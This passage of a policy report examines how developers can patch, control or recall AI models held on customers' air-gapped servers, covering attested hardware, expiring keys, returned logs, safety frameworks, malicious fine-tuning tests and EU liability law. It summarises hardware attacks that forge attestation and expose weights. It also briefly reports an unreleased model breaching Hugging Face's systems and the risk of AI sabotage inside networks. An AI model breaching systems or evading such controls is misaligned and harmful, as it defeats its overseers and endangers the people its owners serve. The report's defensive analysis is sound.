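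On Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, the check also covers the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a GPU releases its own encryption keys only after the checks on both it and the main processor succeed. Someone other than the provider can do the checking. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced that customers of one Google cloud service can have Intel verify a machine before it receives any keys.

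These services normally work over a network, but an air-gapped site could exchange the same files by hand. Staff would carry the machine's signed report out. The provider would check it and encrypt the key so that only that machine's protected environment could decrypt it, and staff would carry the encrypted key back in. If the provider asked for a new report at each 90-day renewal, it could also refuse to renew machines with outdated firmware.

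*From Models to Services* (2026) puts the performance loss below 7% for most requests to language models on Nvidia's previous generation of chips, and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Repairs may cause more trouble. If a processor fails on a Saturday, the replacement cannot open the weights until the provider has approved it, so a site that cannot tolerate a long outage needs a second approved machine.

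*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes two stronger ways of tying weights to hardware. One uses tiny manufacturing differences in a chip as a fingerprint, so that the model runs correctly only on that chip. The other, used by the company Taalas, builds the weights permanently into the silicon. A built-in model is very hard to copy, but nobody can correct it because its memory is read-only, so the provider would have to rely on filters or replace the chip.

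### Gemini in a locked server

In April 2026 the cloud company Cirrascale (2026) announced that it would supply Google's Gemini on customers' premises, with or without an outside connection. The announcement gives little technical detail, but Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, gives more in an interview in VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). He was selling the product, so his account is best read as a description of the design.

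The product is a single Dell server with eight Nvidia GPUs. It can stand in Cirrascale's data centre or the customer's building, and either Cirrascale or the customer can own it. Driggers said that Gemini stays entirely in volatile memory, so "as soon as the power is off, the model is gone". If somebody tampers with the protected environment, the server records a marker of the tampering and shuts down. It then has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. Dell says that the model and the customer's data stay encrypted as they move from the server's main memory to the GPUs' memory.

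A customer can get a new version of Gemini by briefly connecting the server to Google over a private link. If the customer never allows outside connections, Cirrascale unplugs and wipes the old server and brings another with the new version already loaded. Swapping servers avoids most of the work a signed package requires, because the supplier can test the complete machine before it leaves the factory. It also removes the old copy from the building, which an ordinary update cannot guarantee. But each swap requires a delivery and probably interrupts service, so a supplier is unlikely to do it for every new jailbreak.

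The server seems better designed to stop theft than to retire a flawed model. Cutting the power erases Gemini, but the customer controls the power. Driggers mentioned no expiry date, so a customer that kept the server running and refused a swap might keep an old version indefinitely. He also did not explain how a permanently isolated server gets Gemini back after a power cut. If it reloads from an encrypted copy nearby, switching it off does not end access for good. If it needs a visit from Cirrascale, the customer would need good backup power to avoid losing access until then.

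A key that expires after 90 days would partly close this gap, since the server already has the protected environment that a licence program needs. If the supplier owned the server and leased it to the customer, the lease could also give the supplier a legal right to collect it, but the customer would still have to let the supplier in.

### Physical attacks on protected hardware

All these locks depend on the protected environment keeping its secrets from whoever has the machine. Research in 2025 and 2026 has cast serious doubt on whether it can. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, attached equipment costing under $1,000 to the memory of a fully updated server and extracted the key used to prove that Intel machines are genuine. With that key, they could forge reports and also pass Nvidia's check while running the work without any protection.

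Intel has told the researchers that it cannot repair current processors with an update. Intel and AMD both consider such attacks outside the scope of what their products promise to prevent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that makers of server chips gave up resistance to physical attacks in return for speed, and left cloud companies to guard the machines. This trade-off is sensible in a cloud company's data centre, but it works much less well when the machine is in the building of the very customer it is supposed to protect the weights from.

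More attacks followed in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) used a small, cheap device to make a server read old data as if it were new, and could also forge Intel's proof. *Mior* (XCA, 2026) needed no physical access and let whoever controlled the software beneath a protected AMD system read and change that system's memory. A firmware update can often fix a software flaw like this, but an isolated server has to receive the update first.

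An attacker may be able to obtain the weights without forging anything. *CloakLM* (2026) warns that somebody with physical access could read unencrypted weights directly from a GPU's memory, even with confidential computing switched on. Its defence scatters the weights around that memory, which makes them harder to piece together.

None of these groups attacked the Gemini server, and its tamper lock might stop some of their methods. Driggers did not say whether the lock would detect a device attached to the memory. The attacks also take skill and time alone with the machine. An ordinary hospital employee could not carry them out unnoticed, but a customer's own engineers could take a server into a locked room for a month.

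Some proposed defences check where a machine is or who manages it, which ordinary attestation does not. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that attackers could divert a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one, because attestation covers the software but not the location. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes that the organisation managing a machine sign a certificate for its processor's unique number. Anyone checking the machine can then confirm who manages it, which adds about five milliseconds. A provider could use this to send its weights only to a national laboratory's registered servers, and not to one bought second-hand. But Sakurai assumes that attackers cannot reach the organisation's machines, so the method gives no protection against the laboratory itself.

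Better hardware may come first to small devices. In November 2026, AMD announced tamper-resistant chips for AI in edge devices (TechPowerUp, *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*). The chips could suit a drone that an enemy might capture, but they would not protect large servers already in use. Sakurai thought in 2026 that it was unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix for those servers.

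### Logs that come back later

A provider also needs to learn when something has gone wrong. If the provider can't monitor requests live, the customer can record each one, review the records itself and send some back later, perhaps whenever it renews its key. The provider might then learn in April about a jailbreak first used in January, which is too late to stop the first user but early enough to help improve the next filter.

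The software can make the log hard to alter unnoticed by including in each entry a hash of the one before. If an employee deletes Tuesday's entries, the hash in Wednesday's first entry no longer matches the entry before it. An employee could still cut off the end of the log, so the site should regularly copy the latest hash somewhere the employee cannot reach, even onto paper.

Many customers would refuse to hand over full prompts, which may contain patient records or state secrets. They could instead return counts of blocked requests and any successful jailbreaks, rewritten to remove confidential material. One such jailbreak may be more useful for training a new filter than a year of ordinary traffic. The main burden on the customer is the time a qualified person spends reading the logs and deciding what can be shared.

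According to VentureBeat, the Gemini server erases users' inputs at the end of each session unless the customer chooses to save them. This default protects privacy but leaves nothing to investigate after an incident. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* advertises on-premises Gemini with one licence per server, to use "without limits, tracking or surprise costs". The phrase refers to billing, but usage limits and records also help customers notice misuse. Customers can still set limits through Cirrascale's software, which lets administrators allot usage by role.

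A contract can also require the customer to report incidents without waiting for the next batch of logs. It might give the customer three days to report a jailbreak that produces weapons information, and require the report to include the model version, what the user typed and whether the jailbreak still works. A customer that expects to lose its model for reporting a problem will be tempted not to report it. The provider could therefore promise to respond to an honest report first with a fix or a temporary restriction, and to end the licence only if the customer refuses both.

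### Which methods hold against a hostile customer

Most customers who run an unpatched model are slow to update it or employ someone dishonest, but are not hostile themselves. The methods that help in those cases are often useless against an organisation that has decided to keep a dangerous model.

| Method | The customer is honest but slow | One employee is dishonest | The whole organisation is hostile |
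|---|---|---|---|
| Signed package | Works, but late | Works if other staff control installation | The organisation ignores it |
| Small patch or local filter | Works, but late | Works unless the employee can remove it | The organisation removes it |
| Expiring key | Forces a decision by a known date | Works if the employee cannot reset the clock or copy the weights | Works only while the hardware protects the clock and the weights |
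| Attested hardware | Lets the provider make updates a condition of renewal | Works well if guards control access to the machine | Delays the organisation until it carries out a physical attack |
| Server swap | Removes the old copy once it happens | Works | The organisation keeps the server |
| Returned logs and incident reports | Give a late warning | Work if the employee cannot edit the log | The organisation falsifies or withholds them |

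Only expiring keys and attested hardware offer any resistance to a hostile organisation, and they have to be used together. Otherwise the organisation can copy the weights from unprotected hardware before the key expires, or keep running a locked server whose key never expires. The combination would probably stop a company that wanted to keep using a withdrawn model but had no hardware specialists and did not want to be caught tampering.

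These measures would be much less likely to stop an intelligence service, or a company willing to hire the right engineers. Such an attacker needs to obtain an unencrypted copy only once, because nobody can expire or recall it afterwards. A provider that delivers a model to a customer of that kind should assume the customer will be able to keep it permanently.

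## What developers test and decide before releasing a model they cannot recall

If a customer may keep a model permanently, the developer has to decide before delivery whether the customer should have it at all. The largest developers have published rules for such decisions, known as safety frameworks. A framework lists dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each, and commits the company to certain protections once a model crosses one. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a framework in December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve had measures against misuse of deployed models, and eleven had measures against theft of the weights. METR's list of nine elements that recur across the frameworks does not include correcting or recalling a model after release. The closest is a promise by nine companies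 to stop deploying a model if its dangerous abilities emerge before the protections are ready.

### OpenAI's rules for weights and for trusted customers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for model abilities in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it could give someone with basic technical training real help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

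If OpenAI releases the weights of an existing model, its rules require it to reassess the model wherever the old assessment no longer fits. Its tests must also match the access attackers will have, so if the weights will be public, testers should retrain the model as an attacker would. OpenAI treats every test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model. It does not require a larger margin for abilities the tests missed when it won't be able to recall the model.

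To show that a High model is safe from malicious users, OpenAI must make at least one of three claims about every plausible route to severe harm. The claims are that users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model (robustness), that monitoring will catch abusers before they do too much damage, and that the people with access will not misuse the model (trust).

OpenAI cannot monitor use of its model on an air-gapped network. Its evidence of robustness also goes out of date, because one measure it suggests is the time taken to patch a new jailbreak, and at such a site that time depends largely on the customer. Most of the argument therefore has to depend on trust in the customer. OpenAI's suggestions for establishing trust include identity checks, established customer relationships and terms that vary by customer, such as whether it releases the weights. It proposes testing that trust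 by widening access gradually while watching for abuse, but an isolated customer would have to do the watching itself and report what it found.

OpenAI's framework does not mention air-gapped or on-premises deployment. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, rules on unclear cases. Moving a model such as o3 onto a classified supercomputer seems to be such a case, because the weights are on another organization's premises but are not public.

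In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, OpenAI says it chooses protections with the model's "release and distribution strategy" in mind. It also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. For an isolated copy, one such condition would be someone publishing a jailbreak that the site has not patched.

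OpenAI also relies on monitoring after launch to learn whether it needs more protections. For harmful manipulation, such as covert campaigns to sway an election, it thinks monitoring may work better than testing before release. That monitoring would not cover a campaign that ran its own copy of the weights.

OpenAI is now replacing the older document. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the rewrite in August, after one unreleased OpenAI model had breached Hugging Face's systems and another, Astra, had come close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had crossed that threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

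OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes four protections: training the model to behave well, confining it to sealed-off test environments, blocking harmful requests, and monitoring. Only the training would carry over to a copy of Astra's weights. So a customer who knows that Astra was judged safe enough to host still knows very little about whether it would be safe to hand over.

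### Anthropic's exemption for trusted users

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot promise to carry out the industry-wide measures alone, because less careful developers may overtake one that pauses. For models that could significantly help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, it promises to keep filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, along with access controls for trusted users, whom it can exempt from those filters.

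That exemption is the closest Anthropic comes to a rule for isolated customers. Under the 2024 version of the policy, a deployment to sufficiently trusted users needed access controls and monitoring instead of the intensive attack testing that Anthropic required for general access. Non-binding plans from the same month, which are still on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), say it would vet partners on how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their planned use was. This vetting would help compensate for weaker safeguards where a partner needed them. The same plans relied on patching new jailbreaks quickly.

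Claude Gov fits only part of this scheme, because the Pentagon controls who can use it but Anthropic cannot see the monitor's scores or send a quick patch. If vetting is meant to make up for weaker filters, it must also make up for the missing monitoring and patching, and a check made before delivery may not be enough for all three.

Anthropic's policy discusses the theft of model weights at length but does not mention customers who hold them lawfully, air-gapped networks, or recall. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report covering its "publicly deployed" models and some that it uses internally. A model sold only to national security agencies does not clearly fit either category, and Anthropic does not say how it classifies one. A senior official reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. The company would probably have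 to consider during that review what it gives up by deploying a model it cannot patch or recall.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

The other four large developers also set their thresholds by what a model can do. In the versions that METR compared, a model reaches Google DeepMind's first weapons threshold if its help would lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Microsoft rates each dangerous ability as low, medium, high or critical, and the rating for weapons is high if the model gives a moderately skilled person a real advantage in making a known weapon. Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a critical threshold. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that helps a great deal might still pass if other tools help as much.

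None of the thresholds METR quotes depends on where the model runs. That is reasonable for measuring danger, since weights have the same abilities in a data centre and on a laptop. But which protections will work does depend on where the model runs.

Meta had the most direct rule about release. Under its February 2025 framework, a high-risk model had to stay inside the research team until Meta had reduced the risk to a moderate level. Outsiders have had trouble checking such promises. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, points out that Meta later published the weights of its most advanced models without a public assessment against the framework, though the framework had not committed Meta to publishing one.

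### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing it

The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI published in August 2025, are the best-documented case of a developer testing weights it knew it could never recall. Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI described the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained the models as a capable attacker would and measured the result. A normal safety test, which measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, would have been of little use because anybody with the weights can train the refusals away.

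The researchers first trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing requests. They then made two specialised versions. They trained one on tasks related to biological threats, with access to web search, and the other on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles where the player breaks into a test system to find a hidden piece of text. In both cases the training rewarded success, and the researchers used OpenAI's own methods, which were probably better than most attackers could manage. They called this procedure malicious fine-tuning.

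OpenAI asked whether the ordinary model reached High in any tracked category, whether an attacker could retrain it to reach High in biology or cybersecurity, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

It answered no to all three. The retrained versions did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below High in both fields. The biology version had a small lead on some tests over open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, but on most tests an existing open model came close to its score without special training. This comparison was cautious in one way, because the rival models would presumably have scored higher with similar retraining.

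OpenAI also asked outside experts to review its method, among them METR and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI adopted 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked most urgent, and released the models without adopting the other three. Still, few developers have let outsiders examine such a decision before making it.

The result depends heavily on o3's rating. METR quotes an earlier OpenAI finding that models such as deep research, which OpenAI had built on an early version of o3, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats. A model that scores below o3 may therefore be only slightly below the threshold. The tests were also proxies. A model's answers to hard questions about laboratory problems could overstate or understate how much it would help someone in an actual laboratory.

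The other weakness is that the researchers used the training methods and software tools of mid-2025, but people can retrain gpt-oss with the methods of 2026 or 2030. OpenAI can reassess gpt-oss as often as it likes, but it can only respond to the results by warning people.

The exercise needed a skilled team and a lot of computing power. A small developer without these could hire an outside tester, or retrain the model less thoroughly and assume that attackers will do better.

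### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

If the retrained model had turned out to be dangerous, OpenAI could have kept the weights private or tried to remove the dangerous knowledge. Unlearning after training is not robust, so it is more promising to keep the model from learning that knowledge at all. OpenAI had done some of this with gpt-oss by filtering hazardous biology out of the training data.

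*Deep Ignorance*, which Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues published in the same month, measured how well such filtering works. The team, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and UK AISI, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered in two stages. A quick search first picked out documents containing terms linked to dangerous biology. A small model then classified those documents as ones to keep or discard, so that an ordinary article on flu vaccines, for example, could stay in. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

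The filtered models did little better than guessing on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, but did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. The researchers then trained them on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps, using 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by the best methods that developers apply after training. Many of those methods fail within a few dozen steps.

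Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a much better safeguard for an unrecallable model than refusal training, because the owner of the copy cannot simply switch it off. One gap is that the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a model connected to a search engine could look up what it had never learned. Filtering is more useful on an air-gapped network, which has no search engine, unless the site's own library contains the missing material, as a defence laboratory's might.

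A determined attacker could also collect the discarded documents and train the model on them for longer than the researchers did. Filtering works best on knowledge that is easy to separate from other knowledge. Most of what makes a model good at hacking is ordinary programming skill, which a developer can hardly remove from a model it wants to sell to programmers. Filtering also does not help with flattery, carelessness or bad advice, because these do not come from a particular set of documents.

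Honest users lose something as well. A vaccine researcher may need exactly the virology that the filter removes.

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small, so it was unclear whether a larger one would infer the missing knowledge from the remaining training data. In January 2026, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford reported encouraging results in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, they removed individual tokens from the training data, which damaged the model's other abilities less than removing whole documents. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew. Their largest filtered model would have needed about 7,000 times as much computing power to become as good at medicine as an unfiltered one. But that model was far smaller than the leading models of 2026. People who want the knowledge back can also retrain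 a filtered model on medical texts rather than repeat its original training.

Another method might preserve access for the vaccine researcher. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, from December 2025, Igor Shilov, Alex Cloud and colleagues steered unwanted knowledge into a chosen part of the weights during training, then deleted that part. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as after a standard unlearning method. These models were even smaller. If the method works on full-size models, a developer could produce two versions from one training run, giving the complete one to a vetted laboratory and the reduced one to everyone else.

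Developers have to filter training data before or during training, which for a large model can be many months before anyone discusses a particular customer. A developer that expects to supply isolated copies therefore needs to decide early what to filter out.

### Judging a release by what it adds

OpenAI's third question about gpt-oss was whether releasing it would make much difference, given the open models already available. Some developers and researchers think this is the right way to judge any release. They argue that if an equally capable model is already on thousands of computers, withholding another protects nobody and deprives hospitals, researchers and small companies of a model that might be cheaper or better made.

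OpenAI has written a version of this argument into its rules. It may lower the safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must then judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) described the clause more broadly, reporting that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

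The last condition is hard to apply to published weights. OpenAI could train its model to refuse more often than the rival's, but users could remove the refusals from either model.

Anthropic also allows arguments about added risk, but with more requirements. If it thinks the industry's overall risk is high and justifies going ahead partly because its own share is small, it must compare its models and protections with competitors' and explain the benefits of continuing. It must also say what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and an independent trust must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic promises to admit when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

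A developer's estimate of how much risk a model adds depends on what the developer compares it with. Suppose ten companies publish models one after another, each slightly more helpful to a bomb-maker than the last. Every company can truthfully say that it added very little, yet the tenth model may be one that nobody would have released in a single step. Comparing every model with the same fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as the baseline for part of its biological threshold, and Anthropic gives the AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for novel weapons. But OpenAI's clause about rivals and its third question about gpt-oss use a baseline that moves with each release.

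A hosted model such as o3 is a poor measure of what the public already has, because its developer monitors its use and can withdraw it. If OpenAI retired o3, any argument that a downloadable model added nothing beyond o3 would no longer hold, but the downloaded copies would remain. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used o3 mainly as a reference point for the High threshold and compared gpt-oss with open models separately, which is the sounder approach.

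### Asking for a wider margin

Others want developers to be more cautious about releasing weights than about hosting models, because open-weight models have "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it. They would base how openly they share each model on its demonstrated safety, and publish the weights only with credible evidence that somebody can control the risks. They accept that there has been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models so far, but argue that this is weak evidence about more capable models.

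The case for a wider safety margin is that developers' reasons for being relaxed about hosted models don't apply to downloaded weights. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, considers biological and cyber misuse relatively low-stakes if the developer can withdraw the model, because small-scale misuse would probably come first and somebody would notice. With downloaded weights, the developer might not notice the misuse, and could not withdraw the model if it did. The model therefore has to be less dangerous to begin with, to make up for the safety that monitoring and responding would otherwise provide.

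A model that tests just below a threshold in August may already be above it, if OpenAI is right that tests give a lower bound. Even if the model is below the threshold, better tools could bring it above the following year. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out. A developer publishing weights could apply the same caution to the years in which people are likely to use the model, and ask whether it can rule out the model crossing the threshold in that time.

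People who judge by added risk have a good reply to this. Better tools will also improve the rival models that the public already has, so the difference between an old open model and a new one may stay small. A margin that only one company observes also achieves little, because if that company waits, its would-be users may download a less careful competitor's model. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that one developer may withhold a model as too dangerous while another releases a similar one with hardly any testing. They cite a 2024 estimate that open models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated that the gap was down to about three months in December 2026.

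Supporters of a margin can answer that even a few months matter. Three months would be enough for software makers to fix many of the flaws that a new model could find, if they had access to it first. A competitor's future release is also only a prediction, and if every developer treats the others' releases as inevitable, they will all publish and help make the prediction come true. Better tools also may not help every model equally, because a larger model may have abilities that today's tests miss and next year's methods bring out.

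The added-risk argument is convincing when an equally capable model is already downloadable, people use it, and testers have retrained both models in the same way. It is much weaker when the developer compares its model with a hosted one or one that a rival is expected to publish. For abilities that could let a few people kill thousands, a developer should also set a fixed limit that applies regardless of what other models can do, because repeating a rival's mistake gives attackers a second model to choose from and makes the first harder to contain. OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss would have met such a rule, though perhaps narrowly.

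### A vetted laboratory and the downloading public

A developer gives up much the same control over a model whether it installs it on a defence laboratory's closed network or publishes the weights, so it might seem consistent to require the same tests and the same safety margin for both.

That would be too strict on the laboratory when the risk is deliberate misuse. The public includes people who want to build weapons, whereas the laboratory knows who its users are, can dismiss or prosecute them, and keeps the model behind guards and locked doors. Its staff may also gain less from a dangerous answer, since a weapons designer at Los Alamos already knows things about nuclear weapons that no developer would want a chatbot to tell a stranger.

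The developer cannot reverse the release, but the laboratory still can, by repairing or removing its copy, as long as the weights stay in the building.

These advantages disappear if the weights leave the customer's network. An employee could steal them, or a new government could decide to share them with an ally. Because a leak could make the model public, the developer should do the kind of worst-case retraining OpenAI did for gpt-oss, even for a closed network, to learn how dangerous a leaked model could become. It could then accept a more dangerous result than it would for publication, depending on how well the customer protects the weights. Limits on where a model may go, like those on Claude Fable in AWS's AI Factories, also help protect the weights.

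Vetting does much less to prevent harm from a model's errors, or from a model that itself behaves badly. Anthropic warns that AI systems in government may one day have enough access and independence to carry out serious sabotage. An air gap offers some protection, and OpenAI accepts a model's inability to act on the outside world as one argument that it is safe. But a model that can edit the laboratory's own files can do harm without leaving the network, and the developer will not be there to notice. For these risks, the laboratory needs stricter testing than a hosted customer does, on tasks like its own and with the tools and documents the model will have there.

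The word "vetted" also covers very different customers. A developer that runs background checks on a bank's directors learns little about the thousands of employees who will use the model. A ministry may be fully trusted in its own country and still plan to use the model for surveillance that the developer's policy forbids. OpenAI's trust argument works only if the developer has a particular group of users and a particular harm in mind. For example, a developer could reasonably trust Los Alamos to use a model for advanced biology on a guarded machine and still refuse to let the laboratory copy it onto employees' laptops.

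## Legal duties to supply fixes and withdraw products

EU law will soon place much stricter duties than American law on developers that sell isolated models to customers such as water companies. It will require security updates for most software that customers run themselves, and will make the maker pay compensation if a missing update injures somebody. The EU's AI Act adds a duty to correct or recall "high-risk" systems, which are those that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. A developer and a nuclear weapons laboratory can still agree on any update terms, including no updates.

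The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed some of these duties for providers of high-risk systems. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, lists 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses that the AI Act names, such as hiring and water supply.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 53, a transparency law for large AI developers |
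| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting of exploited flaws under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act |
| 9 December 2026 | The EU's new product liability rules, for products that reach the market after this date |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53 |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for the high-risk uses it names (previously August 2026) |
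| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act, including security updates |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for AI in products that already need safety approval (previously August 2027) |

### Whether a model package is a product

The Cyber Resilience Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU and that can connect to a device or network. Whether it covers an AI model depends mainly on who runs the model. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of European Commission guidance, explains that software is a product if users obtain it and operate it on their own side. Software that runs on the maker's servers is generally a service, which the act does not cover. The act therefore usually does not apply to a chatbot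 in a web browser, but it does apply to a Gemini package that a ministry installs on its own servers. Claude in an AWS AI Factory is harder to classify, because the machines are in the customer's building but only AWS staff operate them.

An air gap does not exempt a product from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) count even an offline text editor as connected, because it runs on an operating system that can connect to other machines. A server on an isolated network is connected to the other computers there. But the act does not cover an electronic toy that cannot connect to anything, even though its maker could never update it.

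Whether the act covers a bare file of weights is less certain, because the act defines software as computer code and weights are numbers. A complete package also includes serving software and filters, which are plainly code, and the maker is responsible for the whole product. The Commission may publish guidance on how the act overlaps with the AI Act, which could settle the question.

Publishing weights for free does not necessarily put a model outside the act. The act exempts free and open-source software that the maker does not make money from, but only if the licence lets anyone use, change and share it. A licence that forbids certain uses might not qualify. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid cloud service could be acting commercially.

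### Updates for five years or longer

From 11 December 2027, the maker of a new product must set a support period and deal with the product's vulnerabilities throughout that period. The period must reflect how long people will probably use the product, and it must be at least five years unless they will use it for less. The maker can also consider what buyers reasonably expect and how long competitors support similar products. It must tell buyers the month and year in which support ends, and keep each update available for at least ten years.

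A developer might set a two-year support period for a language model, arguing that customers will replace it by then. That would be reasonable for an office assistant but not for a model inside an industrial controller that will run for fifteen years. The act's preamble also mentions software that stops working when a subscription ends, so a licence key that expires after three years might justify a three-year support period. This would give developers a commercial reason to use expiring keys.

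Makers can stop fixing old versions and fix only the latest one if customers can upgrade to it free and without buying new equipment. Google's one-year support for each minor version of its air-gapped software could fit this rule, provided that upgrades are free and run on the same servers. The rule would not let a developer leave a flaw in last year's model unfixed and instead offer a new model that needs twice as many processors.

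According to the European Commission, the right remedy depends on the risk, and advice to switch off a feature may be enough without a patch. If a very serious flaw has no adequate remedy, the maker may have to recall the product, though the Commission expects this to be rare. Orrick adds that makers must keep testing their products and update the tests as new threats appear.

The Commission mentions air-gapped products as possible examples of "tailor-made" products, for which the maker and a business customer can agree on different terms only for the default security settings and the price of updates. A vendor could charge a ministry for delivering updates by courier, but it could not sell the ministry a product without updates.

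The customer still decides whether to install an update. The act does not require automatic installation in industrial settings where it could interrupt work, and it does not hold the maker responsible if a customer ignores an update.

Products that reach the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from these duties unless somebody substantially modifies them later. Orrick explains that the relevant date for software is when the maker first supplies that version in the EU. A developer could therefore release a package in November 2027 and sell the same version for years without having to provide updates under the act. A patch that only reduces a security risk would not normally end the exemption, but new weights that let the model control other machines probably would, at least for the part that changed.

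The reporting duties already apply, even to older products. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send details within 72 hours, and send a final report within 14 days of having a remedy. It must also tell affected users. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that these duties continue after support ends. The duties could help an isolated site learn about attacks elsewhere, but a maker has to report only what it knows, and it may never hear about an attack inside the site.

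### Whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability

All of these duties concern cybersecurity. An ordinary bug in serving software, like the one in vLLM, clearly counts as a vulnerability. A flaw that lets hidden text in an email make an AI assistant leak files probably does too. Under the act's preamble, makers of high-risk AI systems should consider attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how a system behaves, including data poisoning and adversarial attacks.

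That description fits less well when an authorised user persuades a model to explain how to make a weapon. The user has not broken into anything, and the victims may have no connection with the product. A regulator could argue that the user has defeated a security control. But the act also forbids makers from selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. If every jailbreak counted as one, most language models would probably be illegal to sell, so regulators are unlikely to read the act so broadly.

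Flattery and honest mistakes have even less to do with cybersecurity. A developer could therefore supply every update the act requires without making an isolated model any less likely to help someone build a bomb.

### Compensation for a missing update

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (*Directive 2024/2853*, 2024) sets rules for who pays when a defective product hurts somebody, but it does not require anyone to issue updates. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's tracking page, *Directive 2024/2853*. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

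The directive's preamble, as reproduced by Lexaris, treats software as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats AI providers as manufacturers. The directive therefore covers hosted models, which the Cyber Resilience Act does not. Only individuals can claim compensation, for harm such as injury or damage to private property. If an unpatched model exposes a bank's business files, the bank has to rely on its contract with the vendor.

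The European Parliament's directive *Liability for defective products* treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Normally, a maker can defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from the lack of a safety update that was within its control. Under the directive, a maker has control if it can supply updates itself or through somebody else. A maker can still supply updates to an air-gapped system if a courier can bring them in on a drive.

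Under the preamble, an owner's failure to install an update the maker has supplied is outside the maker's control. But this may not protect an AI developer, because many flaws are already in the weights at delivery. The developer would then need a different defence, such as showing that nobody could have discovered the flaw with the scientific knowledge of the time.

It would be risky for a maker to build a product that cannot accept updates in the hope that having no control over updates would free it from responsibility. A court could decide that the design itself was defective, especially after December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to ensure that updates can address vulnerabilities.

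### A flaw in a water company's isolated model

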